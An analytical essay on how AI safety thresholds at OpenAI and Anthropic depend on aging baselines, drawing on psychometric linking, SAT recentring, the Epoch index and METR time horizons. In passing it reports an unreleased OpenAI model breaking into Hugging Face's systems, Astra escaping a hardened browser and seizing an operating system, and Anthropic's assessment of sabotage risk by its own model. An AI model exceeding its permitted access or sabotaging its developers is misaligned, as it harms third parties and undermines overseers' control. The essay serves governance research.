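OpenAI and Anthropic define their capability thresholds in words, so a new edition of a benchmark doesn't directly change them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

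OpenAI still runs automated tests on each new model and decides in advance which scores suggest that the model may have reached a capability level. A group of company leaders then weighs those scores together with other evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts. OpenAI can therefore replace an outdated benchmark without changing the threshold. But the threshold's wording also depends on a reference. A model gives an attacker "meaningful" assistance only if the attacker can do more with it than without it, so someone has to specify what the attacker has without it.

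### The reference in each threshold

The table quotes what several capability thresholds in two documents compare a model with. The first document is the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers weapons, automated research and AI systems that might sabotage their developers. The second is a template for companies whose models trail the leaders, from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The table also includes a threshold from February 2026 that Anthropic (2026) repeats in its log of changes.

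| What the model is up against | Operative words | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of a fixed year | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons, High |
| AI models of a fixed year | "access only to the best AI models as of 2023" | Anthropic, novel weapons |
| Staff in a fixed year | "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline" | OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High |
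| Progress in a fixed period | "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Anthropic, AI research, February 2026 |
| Progress without AI's help | "double the rate of progress" | Anthropic, AI research, July 2026 |
| A kind of person | "one of a small number of world-leading specialists" | Anthropic, novel weapons |
| Models already released | "frontier models of early 2024" | METR's template |

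Some thresholds have no stated reference. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers AI that can "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Presumably that means more help than they could get from other sources at the time, so by default the baseline would change as those sources do.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks depends partly on current defenses, although it looks purely criterion-referenced. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many "hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. What counts as "hardened" depends on what defenders have done. If they use AI to find and fix flaws, a hardened system in 2028 will be harder to attack than one in 2026, and a model that meets the threshold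 today could fail to meet it then.

A single scale can also use more than one reference. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into tiers of weapons risk. A Tier 1 model offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", and the definition gives no date for that comparison. A Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. As public search engines and free AI models improve, a new model can fit both descriptions, because it adds little to what people can find today but a lot to what they could find in 2021.

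### A control group from 2021

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that attackers could not have caused the harm with existing tools and without frontier AI. Its example of a baseline is the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's public release. This is like keeping old IQ norms on purpose. A psychologist wants to remove the drift since the norm year, but OpenAI wants to count it, so that the total includes AI's help even if each of many models adds only a little.

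Researchers could test a model against this threshold in an experiment with novices. They would pick harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon, give the model to half the participants at random, and see how many in each half succeed. The other half should have only the tools of 2021, but banning chatbots wouldn't be enough to ensure that. Search engines now answer questions with AI-generated text, AI has written many web pages, and participants may have learned laboratory methods from a chatbot before they signed up.

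This makes the experiment much harder to interpret. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of novices would succeed with 2021 tools, 20% with today's internet and 25% with the new model. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people. That is 97 for the 15-point difference from 2021 and about 1,090 for the 5-point difference from today's internet. Researchers who recruited 100 people per group and gave the control group today's internet would have only about one chance in seven of a significant result, even though the model gives the help that OpenAI's threshold describes. A null result from such a trial would be weak evidence that the model is below the line. A third group could help. If some participants used no AI, some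 used the AI already on the market and some used the new model, the researchers could estimate both the total effect of AI and the new model's share.

Comparing with a fixed year can also exaggerate AI's effect. Laboratory kits, instructional videos and published methods have improved since 2021 for reasons unrelated to AI. If those improvements account for 4 of the 15 points, a comparison with 2021 wrongly includes those 4 points in the model's effect. Over time, more models would then exceed the threshold, including weak ones.

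Anthropic's reference to the best models of 2023 is somewhat easier to reproduce if those models are still available, because an experimenter can give one to the control group. The same applies to METR's "frontier models of early 2024", which also have a record of use. If many people have used a model for two years without a catastrophe, that is some evidence that a weaker model is safe to release. But METR gives the date as an example, and a company that chooses a later date allows a model to be more capable before the stricter measures apply.

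### Twice as fast as what?

The February version of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research referred to AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI improves, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Progress also depends on things like computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In a revision on April 2, Anthropic specified the rate of progress.

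The July version has no dates. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if the rate of progress doubles relative to both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to the research and the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. In that case, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling.

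Anthropic gives an example. If computing power and the efficiency of training each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold. Twice the rate of progress means two normal years in one, or growth of 81 times. More generally, the year's growth *G* has to satisfy

$$G \ge \left[\max(G_{\text{expected}},\,G_{\text{past}})\right]^2$$

Using the larger baseline prevents a false alarm when progress recovers after a slow year, but it could miss a real acceleration. For example, a chip shortage might cut the growth expected without AI's help from ninefold a year to fourfold, and AI's help might then raise it to 16-fold. That would double the rate of progress, since two years of fourfold growth would happen in one. But because the past record is ninefold, Anthropic's test would still require 81-fold growth.

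Both baselines will also get harder to update. Once AI contributes significantly to all research at the company, the company gets no new evidence of the unaided rate. The past record then ends at a date that nobody has written down, and the expected rate becomes more of a guess each year.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement explicitly uses 2024 as a reference year. One sign of reaching it would be a model that causes a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such progress took 20 weeks in 2024. If bigger computers had already cut the time to 10 weeks by 2026, a model would need to make research only 2.5 times faster to cut it to four weeks. The framework doesn't explain how to separate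 the model's contribution from that of the computers.

### Novices and experts who use AI

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a much stronger user, a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading programmes. To reach it, a model has to replace the rare specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic puts their number in the hundreds. A trial with first-year students couldn't show whether a model had reached that threshold.

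The people who fit these descriptions change as AI becomes part of ordinary work and study. After years of practice with chatbots, a novice in 2026 may get more out of a new model than a novice in 2021 would have. The same novice may also do worse without AI than one used to textbooks. Both changes would widen the gap between an experiment's groups with and without AI, while AI-written search results would narrow it, so the net error could be in either direction.

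With professionals, the problem is often that nobody works without AI any more. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' 2024 baseline. Asking some of them to work without AI for a month might not reproduce that baseline, because they may be out of practice and their projects may assume that an AI will write most of the code. The company could avoid this by estimating the baseline from 2024 records, if it kept suitable ones.

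Some of OpenAI's newer tiers, which the company calls exploratory, don't specify whether the humans they compare a model with have AI help. The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the top tier for loss of control if, among other things, it is "superior to the most expert humans" on most complex projects. If those experts may use the latest AI, the model has to outperform experts who are using a copy of it, and it might never do so, however capable it became.

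A comparison with humans can also depend on cost. Anthropic counts a model as a replacement for its researchers only if it costs no more than five times as much as they do. Suppose the researchers cost $1 billion a year and a model could do all their work for $8 billion, which is above the $5 billion limit. If the price of running the model halved, the model would cross the threshold without becoming more capable.

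In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a human baseline for the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve and "as human capabilities grow". The company suggests measuring AI partly by perplexity, which it describes as "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

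$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each of the *N* word fragments that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a model that gives each correct fragment a probability of one in eight scores 8.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a particular body of text. Comparing it with IQ is misleading, because IQ ranks a person among other people, and the formula for perplexity involves no human reference population. To turn perplexity into a limit relative to people, someone would have to decide which value corresponds to which human ability. If people become more capable by using better AI, that limit could rise with the technology it is supposed to restrain.

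### Judging only the added risk

A developer can also compare a new model with those its rivals have already released. The argument is that if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones lose the ability to do safety research on the best models.

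In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards in response to another developer's release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework itself also requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own safeguards only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

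The main objection to judging a model only by the risk it adds is that small increases accumulate. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 novices could complete some dangerous procedure with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises that number by a fifth. After ten models, it is about 12 in 1,000. Each model added at most about 2 in 1,000, so its developer could truthfully call its contribution minor, but a comparison with 2021 would show a sixfold increase.

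A model can also add risk when it is no more capable than those already available. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past one company's safeguards, a second company's model with equally good but independent safeguards raises the chance of getting past at least one of them to 19%.

OpenAI's conditions address part of this. If two companies each promise to stay more protective than the other, they can't take turns citing each other as an excuse to relax their safeguards, because only one of them can be the less careful. But if a third company makes no such promise, both can relax their safeguards to just above that company's level. The condition on overall risk helps only if OpenAI measures the increase in risk from a date before the third company's release.

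Anthropic promises to report both comparisons. It will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies heavily on the added risk being small to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to alert the public. Its board and a trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

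That division makes sense because added risk is relevant to whether one company should release one model, but it can't show whether the industry as a whole has become too dangerous.

One of Anthropic's commitments explicitly depends on its lead over competitors. If the company has a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival can end it by catching up, even if Anthropic's model is still just as dangerous.

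### When a test can no longer rule a model out

Many safety tests require less capability than the threshold they are used to check. A model that can't exploit known software flaws, for example, almost certainly can't find and exploit unknown ones. OpenAI notes that failing some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. As models improve, they pass all of these tests, and the developer has to decide what to do without a clear result.

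A developer can treat a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out. OpenAI writes that it has done so, even without direct evidence. This is easy if the consequence is a set of safeguards the company can build anyway, but harder at the Critical level, where the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

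In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High for cyberattacks. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused the internal activities that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, but did not stop all work on the model.

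OpenAI paused more work that summer, after another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI suspended one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold and how much to the break-in.

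By September 1, OpenAI had better evidence. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking the version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical.

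The evidence of dangerous ability is strong, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described successes against only a few kinds of software. The company had to judge whether those successes were enough to meet the threshold, and it chose the cautious answer. It released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, less than four weeks after saying it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

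OpenAI also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any model became Critical. Axios reported on August 18 that the rewrite was in progress. When OpenAI rated a second model Critical on October 27, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the definition from the April 2025 version. Critical is the top of OpenAI's scale, so the company has no higher level for a future model that is much better at cyberattacks than these two.

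Anthropic had run into the same difficulty with automated research. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could release a model if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had put the required safeguards in place. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming hard and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report, similar to the one the threshold would have required, on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. This was a good precaution, because the public got the analysis even if Anthropic's judgement was wrong.

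Two weeks later the company rewrote the whole policy. The first version had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry, and Anthropic can't promise to follow those recommendations alone. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for the change, not the failure of its tests. But it also concedes in the policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

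Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by July. Two of those revisions changed a threshold. The April one clarified the threshold about research, and the May one redefined the threshold for novel weapons. Quick revision keeps the wording current, but it also means Anthropic is rewriting thresholds that its own models are approaching. Anthropic publishes each change, so outsiders can at least check whether the new wording is easier to stay under.

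OpenAI has changed its procedures in a similar direction. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release, with "safety cases" (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

A developer that has to argue that its model is safe can't rely on a test that no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, but it still needs a baseline. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that users won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't specify whether that means more likely than in 2023, than last year, or than they would be with a competitor's model.

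## Can scores from different years be put on one scale?

When a publisher replaces a test, a rule-maker can try to keep an old cutoff by working out which score on the new test requires the same ability. Psychometricians call this linking. They reserve "equating" for the strictest case, in which two editions measure the same thing so closely that their scores are interchangeable.

Linking two editions of a test requires either shared test-takers or shared questions. Researchers who compare Wechsler editions give both editions to the same people. With shared questions, called anchor items, nobody has to sit both tests. If this year's test repeats twenty of last year's questions and this year's candidates do better on them, they are probably more able, and the publisher can allow for that when it scores the rest of the test.

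### How shared questions carry a cutoff across

The usual tool is item response theory, which puts people and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability *θ* and each question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. One more unit of ability raises it to 73%, and two units to 88%. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a common extension that multiplies *θ* − *b* by a "discrimination" value, which is larger for questions that separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply. Statisticians estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of who got which questions right.

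The formula uses only differences, so someone has to choose a zero point, often the average test-taker. Suppose the 2025 and 2026 editions of an AI benchmark share four questions, and a statistician analyses each edition separately, setting zero at that year's average model.

| Shared question | Difficulty on the 2025 scale | Difficulty on the 2026 scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
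| B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The questions are the same, so they look easier only because the average model has improved, by about 0.6. A cutoff of 1.2 on the 2025 scale therefore becomes 0.6 on the 2026 scale. If abilities in each year follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 11.5% of the 2025 models passed the cutoff and 27% of the 2026 models do. (If the spread of abilities had changed as well, the conversion would need a multiplier: θ_new = *A*θ_old + *B*. Here *A* is 1 and *B* is −0.6.)

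The four shared questions give different estimates of the shift. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.18, so their average has a standard error of 0.18/√4, or 0.09. Moving the new cutoff by 0.09 in either direction changes the share of models that pass to 24% or 31%. This error adds to the random error in each model's score, but it affects every model in the same direction. With forty shared questions whose estimates varied as much as these, the standard error would fall to 0.03.

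Publishers often link each edition only to the one before, so the errors build up. If they are independent, the standard error after *k* links is

$$SE_k = SE_1\sqrt{k}$$

which comes to 0.27 after nine links. A consistent bias is worse because it grows in proportion to the number of links. If every link overstated the improvement by 0.05, the cutoff would be off by 0.45 after nine.

Testers can check a chain by comparing its two ends directly. *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2012) compared a 2005 form of the SAT, the American college admission exam, with a 2010 form given alongside it, and found at most a moderate upward drift in the reading and mathematics scales.

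### The SAT changes its reference group

Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*, recounts that until 1939 the SAT's testers set the average to 500 at every sitting, so nobody could compare scores from different years. By 1940 they could see that this was unfair to anyone who took the test with an abler group. They made the verbal scale of April 1941 permanent and linked later editions to it through shared questions. The mathematics scale followed in 1942.

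From then until 1995, a verbal score of 500 meant the average performance of 10,654 people who took the test in 1941. A given score continued to reflect roughly the same ability, but its rank among test takers changed as more and different students applied to college. By 1990 the average was 422 for verbal and 475 for mathematics, though Dorans reports that many people still assumed both were 500. A 1961 review found the reference group outdated but recommended keeping the scale because users were used to it.

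The College Board, which owns the test, replaced the scale in April 1995, using the scores of 1,052,000 students who graduated from high school in 1990. For each old score *x*, the statisticians found *F*(*x*), the share of that group who scored lower, after smoothing out irregularities. They then calculated

$$\text{new score} = 500 + 110\,\Phi^{-1}\big(F(x)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean. The conversion keeps everyone in the same order and puts the middle student at 500. On the verbal test, it added 70 to 80 points almost everywhere. On the mathematics test, it added about 50 points to a score of 380 and almost nothing to a score of 600.

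The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most US college sport, was about to introduce stricter eligibility rules written for the old SAT scale. According to Education Week's *NCAA Changes Rules* (1995), a student with a grade average of 2.5 would need a combined SAT score of 700, and one with a 2.0 would need 900. That December, *Test still takes 3 hours, but has some new looks* (Folkenflik, 1995) gave the NCAA's cutoffs on both the old and new scales.

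| Grade average | Old SAT cutoff | Recentred SAT cutoff | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 700 | 820 | 120 |
| 2.40 | 740 | 860 | 120 |
| 2.30 | 780 | 900 | 120 |
| 2.20 | 820 | 940 | 120 |
| 2.10 | 860 | 970 | 110 |
| 2.00 | 900 | 1010 | 110 |

If the NCAA had left 700 in its rule, it would have loosened the cutoff by about 120 points overnight.

The conversion couldn't be exact for everyone, because the NCAA used the total of the verbal and mathematics scores, which convert differently. By my reading of Dorans's tables, a student with 250 in verbal and 650 in mathematics had a total of 900 on the old scale and about 970 on the new one. That student needed a grade average of 2.0 before the change and 2.1 after it. A student with 500 in verbal and 400 in mathematics also had 900 on the old scale, but about 1,020 on the new one.

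### One scale for many AI benchmarks

AI benchmarks seldom have questions in common, but many models are tested on several benchmarks, so the models can serve as shared test-takers. They suit this role because, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out, language models don't get tired or improve with practice as people do.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They fitted

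$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. This is the item response formula with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once, without using release dates or training compute.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this approach to data that Epoch keeps updating. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more for the same gain.

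With these figures, one can carry a cutoff from one benchmark to the other. A cutoff *s* on a benchmark corresponds to an index value of

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

A score of 70% on ARC-AGI corresponds to 145.4 + 0.847/0.21, or 149.4, on the common scale. A model at 149.4 should score about 58% on WeirdML, which makes that the matching cutoff.

The match doesn't hold for every model, though it holds for a typical one. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Two models with the same index value can therefore fall on opposite sides of a converted cutoff if one specialises.

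Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two models serve the same purpose as an IQ test's reference population but, unlike a population, a finished model doesn't improve from one decade to the next. Published scores still change because Epoch fits all the data together. It warns that scores may shift slightly even for models with no new results, and that it may revisit the two anchors. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one, so a cutoff of 142.5 would have covered it only in the later edition.

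The scores of models far from the anchors can move more. Suppose new data lowered the estimate for GPT-5, shrinking the underlying gap between the two anchors by 5%, and all other estimates stayed the same. Since the index defines that gap as 20 points, a model at 170 would rise to about 172. The difficulty estimates for the benchmarks that matter most for such a model are also the least certain. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them.

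The scale also depends on which benchmarks are included. If someone split one benchmark into two similar halves, Ho and colleagues' method would give its content about twice the weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) proposes a related method that weights each benchmark according to how many others have similar content.

Scores can be incomparable even when they come from the same method. *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, reports that Anthropic built an internal version of Epoch's index with mostly private benchmarks, and that too few results connect the two data sets to compare their scores directly. If that is right, a developer's "capabilities index" score could not simply replace Epoch's.

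### Human working time as the unit

An index value of 150 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the models around it. METR's "time horizon" uses a more familiar unit, the time a human expert needs for a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced it, applied the method to 11 models released between 2019 and 2025. In outline, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

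$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for a task, *β* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It is the item response model again, but with a stopwatch supplying the difficulty of each task.

If a model's horizon is one hour and *β* is 0.6, it should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. It should have an 80% chance of completing a task that is about 12 minutes long.

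A regulator can understand "half of the software tasks that take an expert a day" without looking up a benchmark. The unit is also based on how long tasks take people, so METR can add a task once someone has timed it, even if no earlier model attempted it. Time horizons seem to measure much the same thing as the index. Ho and colleagues could predict the logarithm of a model's time horizon from its estimated capability with an *R*² of 0.85, meaning capability accounted for 85% of the variation.

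But a time horizon is based on how long particular people take to finish tasks. METR cautions in its paper that the result depends on the domain, the mix of tasks, and the skill and context of the people it times. Time horizons are also hard to measure for very long tasks. Human times can become outdated, just as test norms do. If better tools let engineers finish one-hour tasks in 30 minutes, and METR timed all the tasks again, a model's one-hour horizon would fall to 30 minutes even though the model hadn't changed.

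Some models have results on both the old and revised versions of METR's tasks, so scores on the two versions can be linked. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the time horizons of seven of these models on a logarithmic scale. If the revision had multiplied every horizon by the same amount, the line relating new values to old would have a slope of 1. The slope was 1.206, so two models whose horizons differed eightfold on the old version would differ about twelvefold on the new one. No single multiplier would therefore convert all old cutoffs to the new version.

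Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared models, or 23 for a link between two editions of a well-known knowledge test. Few benchmark revisions have that many models tested on both versions. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends that benchmark maintainers run the same models on both versions where continuity matters, and otherwise treat the two as separate tests.

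### Choosing questions to suit the model

Once researchers know the difficulty of each question, they don't need to give every model the whole test. A question is most useful when the tester can't guess the result. In the model with discrimination *a*, the information it provides is

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

With *a* at 1, a question that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides 0.25 units of information, and one it has a 95% chance of answering correctly provides 0.0475. A tester would need about five of the easy questions to learn as much as from one well-matched question. This is also why a saturated benchmark provides so little information about the best models, even if it has many questions.

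Adaptive tests exploit this. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester picks the most informative question for the current estimate of the model's ability, records the answer, updates the estimate and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses the same idea and reports an estimated ability instead of the percentage correct. Two models can then answer different questions and still get comparable scores. A regulator interested in only one cutoff could use mainly questions with difficulty near it.

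The weak point is the first stage, when researchers estimate how difficult each question is. The publisher of the WAIS-5 tested more than 2,000 people for its norms. AI researchers often have only a few dozen or a few hundred models, many of them closely related and from the same company. Costa cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made rankings and difficulty estimates unstable, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) treats similar findings as a reason to check the estimates' reliability before using them.

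Researchers also need a model's result on each question, not just its total. Ho and colleagues used averages because question-level results didn't exist for many of the benchmarks they wanted. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing these results should be standard practice.

### When questions change their difficulty

Linking requires the shared material to keep its relative difficulty across groups and years. If question C is harder than question B for one generation of test-takers, it has to be harder by the same amount for the next. The Norwegian conscript scores were hard to interpret because this stability was in doubt.

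For AI models, the assumption holds only roughly. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated how hard each question on a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge was for 99 early models and for 606 more recent ones. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832, whereas random error alone would have reduced a perfect correlation to 0.967. After allowing for that error, about a quarter of the variation in difficulty among one group of models doesn't carry over to the other. An average over hundreds of questions can still link the scores well if the changes in difficulty cancel out, but a handful of questions could link them poorly.

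Training on a benchmark does more damage because the changes don't cancel out. Suppose the four shared questions leaked before 2026. The average model has really improved by 0.2, but memorised answers make the questions look a further 0.4 easier. The statistician still sees a difference of 0.6 and sets the new cutoff at 0.6, when it should be 1.0. The cutoff then covers 27% of the 2026 models instead of 16%.

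In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) looked for leaked test questions by comparing how models did on original questions and on paraphrases. A model should do equally well on both unless it has memorised the originals. They first tried the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. This training widened the gap between original and paraphrase by 18.7 percentage points on average, while training on legitimate practice material left it almost unchanged.

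They then ranked 47 public models by their results on the original questions and again by their results on the paraphrases. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. This is reassuring for a cutoff based on rank, such as "the ten best models", but much less so for one based on ability, because the rankings would match if all the models had memorised the questions to the same degree, and also if none had. They therefore can't show how far leaks have raised the models' scores overall. Individual results can also be inflated even when the rankings are stable. Xiao and Cheng estimated an excess of 16.4 points for one model on a test of school mathematics, enough to lift it over many cutoffs.

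The standard remedy is to find shared questions that behave differently from the rest, drop them and link the scores again. This works when a few questions have leaked. If most have leaked, the clean questions stand out instead, and the statistician may drop those. Questions written after the models were trained are a better check, but someone then has to establish how difficult they are.

The assumption is even harder to defend when people and models are put on one scale. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent attempt to add human performance to Epoch's scale, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. A single difficulty value can't describe such a benchmark for both groups. The author therefore tried a version with four abilities, which describes the differences better but no longer gives one number to compare with a cutoff.

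### What a converted cutoff keeps

A rule-maker who knows which scores on two scales match still has to choose whether to convert the cutoff or the person's score, and the two can give opposite results. Suppose an IQ test's norms are 20 years old and scores on it run 6 points too high. A man scores 73 on it, which matches 67 on current norms. If the rule-maker preserves the cutoff's rank in today's population by keeping it at 70 and converting the man's score, his 67 is low enough to meet it. The rule-maker could instead preserve the ability that 70 stood for when the norms were new. That means converting the cutoff to 64 on current norms, and the man's score is then too high to meet it.

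The NCAA converted its cutoffs to the recentred SAT scale, with 700 becoming 820, so the new rule required about the same performance as the old one, whether or not the old cutoffs had been sensible. In *What's Wrong with Proposition 48 and 16?*, FairTest, a group that campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests, quotes the 1989 president of the organisation that ran the SAT as saying that the original cutoff of 700 was "not based on any validity study" and seemed arbitrary.

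The NCAA removed the minimum score of 820 for students entering in 2003 and let better grades make up for lower scores (NCAA News, 2005). It kept the sliding scale and converted it again after the College Board redesigned the test in 2016. In the NCAA's *Division I Academic Requirements*, an old score of 700 matches a new score of 790, and both are paired with a grade average of 2.8. That 700 is on the recentred scale, so it represents a weaker performance than the 700 in the original rule.

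A rule-maker setting an AI threshold usually wants to hold danger constant, and danger depends on more than the model's ability. Suppose a regulator requires safeguards for models that score 50% on a hacking test, because in 2026 a model at that level can break into ordinary hospital networks. Linking could find the matching score on a 2028 test. But if hospitals had fixed their networks by then, a model with that score might no longer be able to break in. Also, if running a model had become a hundred times cheaper, criminals might succeed with a weaker one by letting it try a hundred times as often.

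## Which ways of writing a threshold hold up as its reference ages?

Linking can show where an old cutoff belongs on a new scale, but someone still needs the authority and a reason to update the rule. The threshold's wording determines who that is and what happens if they never update it.

In 1959 the US Federal Aviation Administration barred airline pilots from flying after their 60th birthday, and the limit stayed at 60 until Congress raised it to 65 in 2007. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) uses this limit to compare ways of drafting a rule. The agency could instead have barred any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. This wording states the real concern, but a pilot couldn't tell from it whether he could fly the next year. Another option was to publish long tables combining age with factors such as experience and blood pressure, which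 would be more accurate but much harder to use.

Drafters of the thresholds for IQ and AI have had at least six designs to choose from:

1. a fixed number with a scheduled review, as in California's law on frontier models
2. a number that an agency may amend, such as the European Union's 10^25 operations
3. a number that changes every year by a formula (indexing)
4. a relative line, such as a percentile or a set distance from the leading model
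5. a number that only opens an inquiry, or creates a presumption that the person or company may rebut
6. a described ability, with the choice of test left to whoever applies the rule

A good design tracks the rule's purpose, lets people know in advance where they stand, and is hard to evade. Drafters also need to know who must keep the threshold current and what happens if nobody does. They tend to neglect the second question, even though missed updates are common.

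### Numbers that wait for someone to act

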